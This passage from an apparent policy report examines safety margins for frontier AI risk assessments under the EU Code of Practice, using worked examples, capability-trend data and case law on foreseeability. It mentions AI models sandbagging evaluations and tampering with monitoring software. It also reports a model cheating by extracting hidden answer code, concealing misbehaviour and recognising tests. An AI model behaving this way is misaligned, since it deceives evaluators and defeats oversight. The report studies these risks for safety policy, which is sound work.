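Engineers find a rope's breaking load by loading ropes until they break. AI providers can't keep making a model more capable until it causes a catastrophe, so they have to infer the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous from tests that measure its abilities rather than the harm it would cause.

Steel keeps its strength or weakens at a known rate, but an AI model can become more capable after its assessment, because the developer trains it further or users connect it to better tools. AI safeguards also face deliberate attack, unlike a bridge in the wind. Criminals search a filter for gaps, and one who finds a gap can tell the rest. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a rope cannot do. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025)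 as a template that companies can adapt for their own safety policies. Its risk scenarios include a model that deliberately underperforms in evaluations to hide what it can do.

The factor of five for ropes is also based on generations of experience. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have so far made comparatively little use of reliability engineering and related methods for frontier AI, and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. An AI provider can still use the structure of these methods (a limit, a list of uncertainties and an allowance for each), but not the numbers.

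### The three sources of uncertainty in Measure 4.1

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

The first is the source of the risk. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes more capable after the assessment. The margin has to cover the provider's own updates, because the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat any further training by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must describe in the Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. If it plans a major round of training but its margin allows for almost no improvement, the AI Office can see the contradiction.

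The second is the assessment. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, which is called *under-elicitation*. They might use clumsy prompts or stop a test too early, while an attacker spends months building tools around the model. The provider can also look at how accurate similar assessments have been. If its past estimates were usually too low, the next one probably will be too.

The third is the effectiveness of mitigations, which someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert. A user can circumvent a filter by rephrasing a forbidden request until it gets through. A thief can deactivate the filter by running a stolen copy of the model without it. The model itself could subvert a mitigation, for example by tampering with the software that monitors it.

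Measure 4.1 doesn't specify how large each of the three allowances should be, how to combine them, or how confident the provider should be that the margin is wide enough. The provider has to commit to something in its Model Report, but it could try to do so without using numbers.

### How the requirement developed

The drafters had been more specific in their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March.

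| | March 2025 draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the margin | "Sufficiently wide" and appropriate to the risk | Appropriate to the risk |
| Form | Quantitative where possible, otherwise qualitative or another suitable approach | Not specified |
| Methods | State of the art, where available | No separate requirement for the margin |
| Failure of mitigations | Covered mainly by a separate rule on mitigations | One of the margin's three sources of uncertainty |
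| Place in the process | Analysis of the risk | Decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

In the draft, a quantitative margin could be a percentage or a proportion. A provider that couldn't produce one could instead set its milestones cautiously or put more resources into elicitation. The drafters said they added this flexibility because safety margins were crucial but "still a developing practice".

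The final version is better organised. A single margin now covers both capabilities and mitigations, and it applies at the point of decision, where it can stop a release. But the final version drops the preference for numbers, the only part of the requirement that encouraged providers to set a margin that outsiders could check. The words "sufficiently wide" remain only in Appendix 2, for comparisons with a safe reference model.

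The drafters also revised how often a model should be reassessed, which determines how long a margin has to last. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, required reassessment at least every six months. The third draft replaced the fixed cycle with flexible triggers to avoid unnecessary work. Under the final Code, six months is again the usual interval between Model Report updates for the most capable models. The November 2025 version of METR's framework accordingly schedules a full reassessment of these models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

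### A worked example

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a provider measures hacking ability by *task horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The provider has decided that its current safeguards are adequate for horizons of up to 16 hours, so 16 hours is the limit. It will reassess the model in six months. It expects the horizon to double every four months, and it thinks its tests may understate the horizon by a factor of two.

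The calculation has three steps:

1. Six months contain one and a half doublings, so the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83, before the next assessment.
2. Multiplying by 2 for weak elicitation gives a total safety factor of about 5.66.
3. The highest acceptable measurement is 16 / 5.66, or about 2.8 hours.

A model that scores 2.5 hours would pass, because 2.5 × 5.66 is about 14 hours. But the provider also has to consider the confidence interval of its measurement. If the interval runs from 1.6 to 3.9 hours, the upper end implies a possible horizon of 22 hours in six months, which is over the limit. A careful provider would compare the upper end with 2.8 hours, and the model would fail.

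The result is sensitive to every assumption. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Total factor | Highest acceptable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 2.8 hours |
| Reassessment after 3 months | 3.4 | 4.8 hours |
| Reassessment after 12 months | 16 | 1 hour |
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 3.6 | 4.4 hours |
| Tests may understate ability threefold | 8.5 | 1.9 hours |

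The growth factor deserves the most scrutiny. A doubling time usually describes progress from one leading model to the next. If the provider stops training a model after release, better tools may still make it more capable, but probably not at that pace. If the provider keeps training it, the model could improve as fast or faster. The provider should therefore base the growth factor on its plans for this model, and use the industry trend only if it has nothing better.

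The elicitation factor depends partly on who might misuse the model. The third draft required testers to match the elicitation that potential misusers could realistically achieve, and noted that some misusers couldn't draw out a model's full abilities. A factor of two may be too high for a lone amateur and too low for a well-funded criminal group.

### Combining the factors as probabilities

Multiplying 2.83 by 2 treats both numbers as certain, but the provider has a range of plausible values for each. The right margin depends on where 2.83 and 2 fall in those ranges.

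Suppose first that both factors are cautious values, each with only a 5 percent chance of being too low. The middle estimates are 2 for growth and 1.41 for elicitation. If the two errors are independent and follow a *lognormal distribution* (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the chance that they multiply to more than 5.66 is only about 1 percent, because both would have to be unusually large or one would have to be extreme. A provider that tolerates a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit needs a total factor of only 4.6, so it could accept a measurement of up to 3.5 hours.

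Now suppose that 2.83 and 2 are the middle estimates, with the same relative spread. A model that measures 2.8 hours then has a 50 percent chance of exceeding the limit before the next assessment, because the fixed factors cover the expected error but not a larger one. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the provider needs a total factor of about 9.2 and can accept a measurement of at most 1.7 hours.

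| What 2.83 and 2 represent | Chance of exceeding the limit at 2.8 hours | Highest measurement with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious values | 1% | 3.5 hours |
| Middle estimates | 50% | 1.7 hours |

The same two numbers can therefore describe a strict margin or almost none. A provider that reports a factor without stating how likely that factor is to be too small omits the most important detail. In the example, the doubling time of four months seems to be a middle estimate and "may understate it twofold" seems to be a cautious one, so the margin is somewhere between the two rows.

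Whether the errors are independent matters here too, because a new technique that reveals hidden ability today may also speed up improvement over the next six months. If the errors always occurred together, a provider with cautious values would be back at 5.66 and 2.8 hours. When nobody knows how the errors are related, simple multiplication is safer, provided that each factor is already a cautious value.

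### A tenfold error in a safeguard

Errors in safeguards can be larger than errors in capability. In the hospital example, an unprotected model would add €115 million of expected damage a year and the company's budget was €20 million, so its safeguards could let through at most 17 percent of misuse. If tests show a *leak rate* of 5 percent, the remaining damage would be €5.75 million a year, which appears to be well within the budget.

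If the true leak rate is ten times the measured rate, half of all misuse gets through and the damage is €57.5 million, almost three times the budget. To allow for an error of that size, the company would have to require a measured leak rate of at most 1.7 percent, which means its safeguards must stop about 98 percent of misuse in tests instead of 83 percent.

A company can test each of its two filters perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many harmful requests get past both. Suppose each filter lets through 10 percent of harmful requests. If the filters fail independently, only 1 percent get past both, but if the same trick defeats both, 10 percent do.

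The provider can't multiply this factor of ten by the 5.66 from the task horizon example, because the first applies to shares of misuse and the second to hours. To combine them, it needs a risk model that converts both into a common unit, such as expected damage. No factor on the leak rate covers theft of the model, so the provider needs separate protection against that.

### Margins in company practice

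METR's example framework shows how a company might write the Code's requirement into its own policy. Its passage on safety margins restates the Code's three sources of uncertainty and adds that margins will be appropriate for each risk, but gives neither a number nor a procedure for choosing one. METR doesn't present the framework as a model of good practice, and in the November version it denies that the document reduces risks to acceptable levels.

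Two other parts of the framework are more useful. The first lists known weaknesses of safeguards that should inform the margin. For example, people can split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several models, and monitoring may identify a malicious user only after the damage is done. A provider could turn this list into a margin by estimating how much each weakness would raise the leak rate. The second states some tiers in hours, so a provider can apply a safety factor to them. The lower tier for cyber offence, for instance, begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical expert eight hours.

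A change in the limit can easily outweigh a margin, as the two versions of the framework also show. In August 2025 the tier for automated AI research began at projects that take experts eight hours. By November it began at 40 hours, although with stronger protection against theft. With a safety factor of 5.66, the highest acceptable measurement would have risen from 1.4 hours to 7.1, close to the old limit of eight. A company that raised its limit this way could truthfully report that its margin was unchanged.

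Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* below its corresponding Critical Capability Levels, so that it gets a warning before a model could reach a level between two rounds of tests. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one of its cyber levels without reaching the level itself, and that it had accelerated its work on mitigations in response. But Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure for the distance between an alert threshold and its level, so outsiders can't tell whether that distance is large enough. Alert thresholds also mainly cover growth in capability, so the company would need a separate allowance for safeguards that fail.

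The early versions of Anthropic's policy had the most concrete margin. The first version, from 2023, measured progress in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase, and the tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that only just passed one test would therefore still be at least a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next.

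Anyone with access to the training records could check this. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Six times as much compute might bring a small improvement on one task and a large, sudden one on another. Much of the progress since then has also come from better training methods after the main run and from letting models reason for longer. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, relied more on judgement and called for informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round.

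### Margins that nobody can check

If a provider writes that it has applied "an appropriate margin", the AI Office cannot tell whether the margin was wide enough, or whether there was one. A precise number would often be false precision, as providers can point out. But a provider can still give a range for how wrong its assessment could be, because its decision about release implies some view of that.

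A qualitative margin can also be verifiable if it is a rule about what the company will do. For example, the rule "We apply the next tier's safeguards once the model solves any task in the hardest category" contains no safety factor, but two people could agree on whether the company followed it.

A provider can also compare numerical margins with what happened later. Suppose it has made 20 independent assessments, each with a margin that should have had only a 5 percent chance of being too small. It should expect about one failure. If four models exceeded their predicted range, the margins were almost certainly too thin, because four or more failures would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. A provider could do this now with its older models, and the result would be good evidence for the "historical accuracy" that Measure 4.1 mentions.

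### Margins on top of margins

Companies can fairly complain that the total margin is too large if each team adds its own allowance. Suppose five teams each double the estimated risk as a precaution, and each factor of two has a 5 percent chance of being too low. The total factor is 32, which would cut the acceptable measurement in the task horizon example from 16 hours to 30 minutes. If the errors are independent and have the same spread as before, a factor of about 12 would keep the chance of exceeding the limit at 5 percent, and the acceptable measurement would be 1.3 hours. Under the same assumptions, the factor of 32 reduces that chance to about 1 in 10,000, without anyone having decided that the margin should be that strict.

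That excess does harm, because restricting a model that helps attackers find flaws in software also takes it away from defenders who would use it to repair them. A company can avoid this by keeping the individual estimates realistic and adding the margin once, openly, at the end. It might still want the stricter margin for the gravest risks, but it should choose that deliberately.

A wide margin also leaves the provider with options. A model that fails the test at 2.8 hours may still be acceptable with the next tier's safeguards. The provider could also reassess the model monthly, which would reduce the growth factor to about 1.19 and raise the highest acceptable measurement to 6.7 hours. Or it could improve its elicitation, which would reduce the elicitation factor. When margins depend on evidence in this way, providers benefit from learning more about their models, which they would not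 do under a fixed hundredfold factor.

### Hazards nobody imagined

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, although its designers had allowed for much stronger winds. Their safety margin covered only the steady push of the wind, because they had not foreseen that the wind could make the deck twist until it broke.

A provider can make the same mistake with a model. A large margin on hacking tasks gives some protection against an unforeseen danger that also requires long, independent work, because the provider will hold back models that are good at such work. It gives no protection against a danger that a fairly weak model could cause if millions of people used it at once. Doorn and Hansson's point that safety factors help with unknown failures therefore only partly applies to AI.

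Providers need open-ended tests and safeguards that work whatever the cause to protect against hazards nobody has imagined. Staged release is one of the better options because it lets a provider discover an unexpected danger while few people have the model. The provider must still be able to withdraw access, which rules out releasing the parameters for download at the start. The third draft of the Code made it a general duty to proceed in stages where necessary, for example by starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results came in. The final Code lists staged access only as an example of a mitigation.

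## How large the uncertainties behind a safety margin are

The worked example in the previous section rested on guesses that a model's task horizon would grow 2.83-fold in the six months before its next assessment and that tests might understate the horizon by a factor of two. Since 2025, evaluators have published measurements that allow a rough check of both guesses, along with a few results on how well safeguards hold. The growth guess looks reasonable for a company that keeps training its model, but the guess about tests looks too low for some of the newest models, in one case by a factor of more than ten.

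### How fast the leading models improve

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped introduce the task horizon at METR. The team timed human experts on software tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. When METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks in January, later starting years gave shorter doubling times. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same calculation for hacking tasks. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November. It found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can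 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9-fold |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6-fold |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1-fold |
| AISI, hacking, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7-fold |
| AISI, hacking, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold |
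| METR's November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold |

The last column is calculated from the doubling time. The 89-day figure deserves some caution, because it covers a short period and METR corrected a mistake in its calculations about five weeks later.

A provider that based its margin on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have allowed for 1.7-fold growth in hacking ability over six months. Three months later, AISI's best estimate was 2.4-fold, and two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even this faster trend. AISI had tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which moved the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, far from the eight months it had estimated in November. This kind of check can therefore make a trend look much more stable than it is.

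The pace may have changed again. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If task horizons sped up in the same way, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months, and the six-month growth factor would rise from 2.8 to 8. Across METR's range, the growth factor would be between 3.9 and 23.

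A lot depends on that "if." METR measured progress on an index of benchmarks, which can rise twice as fast without time horizons doing so. METR also thinks the index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such jump, although it comes from public models only.

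Forecasters who follow the field closely have also been surprised. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at roughly 40 hours, though on a new set of tasks. An outcome she gave a one-in-five chance doesn't make her forecast bad, but a provider that had based its safety margin on her middle estimate would have used it up before the end of the year.

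### How one model improves after release

All of these trends compare one model with the next, so they are a poor guide to a model whose parameters stay fixed after release. Such a model becomes more useful to an attacker only if people find better prompts, connect it to better tools, or let it work for longer.

A limited test budget can make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI limits each hacking task to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. Because this gap already exists on the day of release, a provider should treat it as an error in the assessment, which a larger test budget would reduce, and not as monthly growth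 in capability.

Estimates of a model's capabilities may not hold if the provider keeps training it. AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. This gap could be luck, since with 10 runs each, two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the later checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates, as a new release would.

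For a model with fixed parameters, the growth factor may therefore be close to 1, provided that the tests used generous budgets and good tools. For a model still in training, the trend from one model to the next is a reasonable guide, and the table suggests a factor of at least 2.4 for hacking. A provider that chose 1.7, the official estimate a year ago, would be using a number that AISI has since abandoned.

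### Sampling error and the ceiling of the tests

Even a careful measurement with one test set leaves a wide range of plausible values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's time horizon estimates for recent models, with their 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Interval | Upper end divided by estimate | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 2.1 | 49 minutes |
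| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 2.3 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 5.1 | 70 minutes |

The interval widens sharply for Opus 4.6 because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. AISI has the same difficulty because Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest hacking tasks every time, even with the token limit.

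Adding more long tasks can reduce this error. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But timing a person on a long task can take days, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The estimated horizon also depends on which tasks are chosen. When METR changed the set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

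The last column of the table shows why the success rate used to define a tier matters. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, a tenfold difference on the same curve. The 80 percent figure is more useful to a company that wants to delegate work, but a criminal can try again after a failure. If an attack succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one success 65 percent of the time, so even a 50 percent horizon may understate the risk of misuse.

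However, attempts aren't fully independent. On tasks roughly as long as GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only on the mixed tasks. A provider can measure how much they help by running each dangerous task many times and reporting how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

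### Test set-ups

A model needs software to pass it instructions, give it tools and store its earlier work. Changing that software can affect the result more than changing the model does. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

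These scores are hard to convert into a safety factor. The second is 1.6 times the first, but the share of failures fell from 37.3 to 0.1 percent, a factor of more than 370. Because the scale stops at 100, neither ratio shows how much harder a task the model could have handled. Horizons measured in hours avoid this problem as long as some tasks remain too hard for the model.

A developer's own software doesn't always get the best performance from its model. In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max using METR's own software. Preliminary tests with Codex, the software OpenAI makes for its coding models, gave less than an hour. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working. A provider that had tested the model only with its own product would have understated the horizon almost threefold, even without trying to make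 the model look weaker. A factor of two for weak elicitation would not have covered that difference, and nobody knows whether METR's software was the best available.

### Cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores such attempts.

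| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of round-the-clock work. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Seven months earlier, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success had raised its horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4.

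Before any margin is applied, Sol would be below the worked example's 16-hour limit under the first rule and above it under the other two. A provider that chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose which side of the limit the model fell on. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators settle disagreements about a threshold while designing the test. They should also decide then how to score cheats. The paper also recommends testing at a margin around the critical level as well as at the level itself, which would at least show whether a model had passed it comfortably or barely.

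The right rule probably depends on the risk. A model that breaks into the scoring software instead of writing the requested program has not shown that it can write the program, so METR's standard rule makes sense for software engineering. But finding and exploiting a hidden flaw is close to the skill that the cyber offence tier is supposed to measure. A provider could score the same attempt as a failure for the software engineering tier and as a warning for the cyber offence tier.

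METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the direct measurement contributed little to it, so any unexpected capabilities in Sol would have been hard to detect.

### Help for novices in biology

Assessing biological risk requires measuring how much a model helps a person who could not do the work alone. The best way to measure this is a randomised trial, in which some participants get a model and others don't. One trial with 153 novices, using models from mid-2025, estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

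The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so a provider could truthfully report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. But the data are also compatible with novices succeeding up to 2.62 times as often. A cautious provider would use that figure, which is 1.9 times the central estimate. Halving the width of the interval, measured as a ratio, would take about four times as many participants, or around 600. The industry could run a trial that size, though it would be expensive for a single company.

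The models in this trial are more than a year old, and a larger trial would have the same problem because laboratory trials take months to run. Other tests suggest that models now give more help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* cites AISI's view that some barriers that kept risky research to trained specialists are weakening, partly because models can shorten a design step in genetic engineering from weeks to days. Nobody can convert that finding into a new value for the uplift, because the effect of a faster design step depends on whether novices fail mostly at design or at the laboratory work.

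### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better, or show less ability, than it would in use. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment when METR evaluated it, but METR did not report a rate.

If a model deliberately failed every test it recognised, and recognised 20.6 percent of tests at random, its measured success rate would be 79.4 percent of the true rate, and multiplying by 1.26 would correct the error. But recognition is unlikely to be random. Tests about weapons or escaping control may be easier to spot than ordinary programming tasks. If so, the model could hide most of its dangerous capabilities while recognising only a fifth of tests overall. The 20.6 percent figure also covers only recognition that testers can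 detect, usually because the model mentions it in its written reasoning.

METR found no sign that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had deliberately underperformed, but it described its evidence as weak. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that training had given the model no incentive to hide information, and it did not verify that assurance.

It can even be unclear whether evidence indicates more risk or less. Sol cheated openly and sometimes tried to conceal misbehaviour, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A safety margin has to widen as some observed quantity gets worse, but here evaluators can't be sure whether seeing more misbehaviour is worse than seeing less.

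### How often safeguards fail

Official tests of safeguards mostly measure how much effort it takes to get past them. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, which summarised two years of its research, found that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they examined. For biological misuse, expert testers needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. Safeguards can therefore improve quickly when a company invests in them.

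The effort needed to get past the filters is different from the leak rate in the hospital example, which was the share of misuse that gets through. Filters that take an expert seven hours to bypass will stop an impulsive amateur but barely slow an organised group. If the expert then publishes the method, the next person needs only minutes. If 5 percent of would-be misusers know a way past the filters, the leak rate is about 5 percent. If half of them learn it, the leak rate rises to 50 percent, although the filters and the model are unchanged. This change alone is enough to produce the tenfold error in the previous section.

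Testers can put a statistical limit on a leak rate, but only for the kinds of attack they try. The hospital example, with a tenfold allowance, required a rate below 1.7 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to make about 175 independent attempts, all of them unsuccessful, and a new attack method would make the result obsolete. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats tests of a protected model as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

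They want companies to test the model both with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards helps set the margin because safeguards can't do worse than fail completely. In the hospital example, the unprotected model would add €115 million of expected damage a year, so a safeguard failure can't raise the added damage above that, however clever the attackers are. If the measured leak rate is 5 percent, the true rate can be at most 20 times as high. This limit is firmer than any available for elicitation, but it depends on measuring the unprotected model properly. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported both tests.

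### Benchmarks that overstate the danger

All of these errors except sampling and the choice of tasks tend to make a model look safer than it is. Benchmarks also err in the other direction, and providers could argue that this already gives them a margin. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore about two to four hours or less, while on METR's benchmark it is a working week for the best model. This gap of ten times or more is too large to ignore, although the two measures use different tasks and probably a different mix of models.

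Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about current abilities, and that the gap between the two is growing. METR also treats its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what models can do in messier conditions. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them.

Subtracting this gap from the margin would still be risky, because the gap is largest where success is hard to define, and attackers usually know whether they have got in. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly notes that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. That is reassuring about research judgement but much less so about hacking. OpenAI's own figures are also changing, with success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubling from 23 to 46 percent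 between March and October. A provider that wants credit for the gap should measure it for the particular risk and repeat the measurement at each assessment.

### Comparing published margins with the measurements

A provider can put rough limits on some of these uncertainties. Growth over six months is plausibly a factor of about 2 to 4 if the pace holds, the interval gives the sampling error, and testing the model without safeguards puts an upper limit on the effect of their failure. Elicitation is harder to bound, because testing can establish a minimum for a model's capability but never a maximum. Test recognition is the hardest. Any number for it would have no basis, so a provider can probably only rank its results, placing more trust in those from tests the model seemed not to recognise.

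The most explicit published margin comes from METR, an outside evaluator, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible time horizons and growth rates, assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model about two months earlier, and took a value that only 2.5 percent of the projections exceeded. This raised the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, 5 times as long. METR thought most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours, 7.4 times the measured horizon, and considered even 20 hours too short for the dangers it was assessing.

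METR's projection was for OpenAI's future models, so other companies' models are not a strict test of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed well below METR's worst case, at 5.9 hours. But in February, with two months of the projection period left, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a central estimate of 12 hours on a revised set of tasks. That was close to the worst case, which was meant to be exceeded one time in forty, and the upper end of the model's interval was four and a half times the worst case.

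The same components now give a larger factor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the interval is 3.5 times the lowest estimate, and six months of growth at the November pace adds a factor of 3.2. Multiplying them gives about 11, before any allowance for cheating, a better set-up or test recognition. This method is cruder than METR's and somewhat stricter. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a four-month doubling time, it would have given about 6, where METR got 5. Even allowing for that difference, the required margin has grown considerably in seven months, mostly because the tests have become less informative.

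METR's factor of 5 was thus too narrow for the models of 2026. METR explicitly excluded breaks in the trend, and the factor did not cover misuse or the failure of safeguards. Providers have published less. Anthropic's sixfold buffer in effective compute, from 2023, covered only growth, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for the distance between its alert thresholds and its critical levels. No published margin described here covers all three of the Code's sources of uncertainty, so none is as wide as these results suggest it should be. A provider may have given the AI Office a better margin in an unpublished Model Report.

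## Which uses and misuses are reasonably foreseeable

A safety margin allows for errors in a risk estimate, but it can't make up for leaving out the people who would do the harm. A provider could measure its model's hacking ability perfectly, consider only honest customers, and conclude that the model poses no risk of cyber offence. The AI Act and the Code use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to limit what a provider may leave out, but neither defines it.

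### What a diligent provider should expect

A use or misuse is reasonably foreseeable if a competent and diligent provider, with the information it had or could have obtained, should have expected it as a real possibility. The standard is objective, so it doesn't depend on what the provider's staff had in mind.

A use can be reasonably foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. If a company's safety team never considered that criminals might reach its model through stolen customer accounts, that use was still foreseeable, because account theft is so common that the company should have considered it. An event can also be foreseeable without being probable, such as a theft of the model that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. However, an event isn't reasonably foreseeable just because someone can imagine it. A novelist could describe a model that puts a hospital's staff into a trance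 with a few harmless-looking sentences, but nothing known about people or models supports this.

British judges have applied the standard in negligence cases for about a century. Their decisions don't bind the AI Office, which applies EU law, but they cover situations that the Act's wording leaves open. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords required only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, and burns from a paraffin lamp were, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

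A foreseeable risk may still be small enough to ignore. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman in the road outside a ground. The club was not liable because players had hit the ball that far only about six times in 30 years. But in the second *Wagon Mound* case (1966), about oil that leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour and caught fire, a small risk was enough for liability because stopping the leak would have cost nothing. Foreseeability determines whether someone has to consider a risk, but whether they must act on it depends on how large the risk is and how hard it is to prevent.

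A provider can't defend itself by pointing out that its competitors missed the same danger. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owner of two tugs liable because the boats had no working radios and so missed a storm warning, although few tugs carried radios at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### From product safety to AI models

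ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of safety standards, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a chair manufacturer has to expect that people will stand on its chairs. The guide includes the behaviour of children and elderly people as well as the average customer's.

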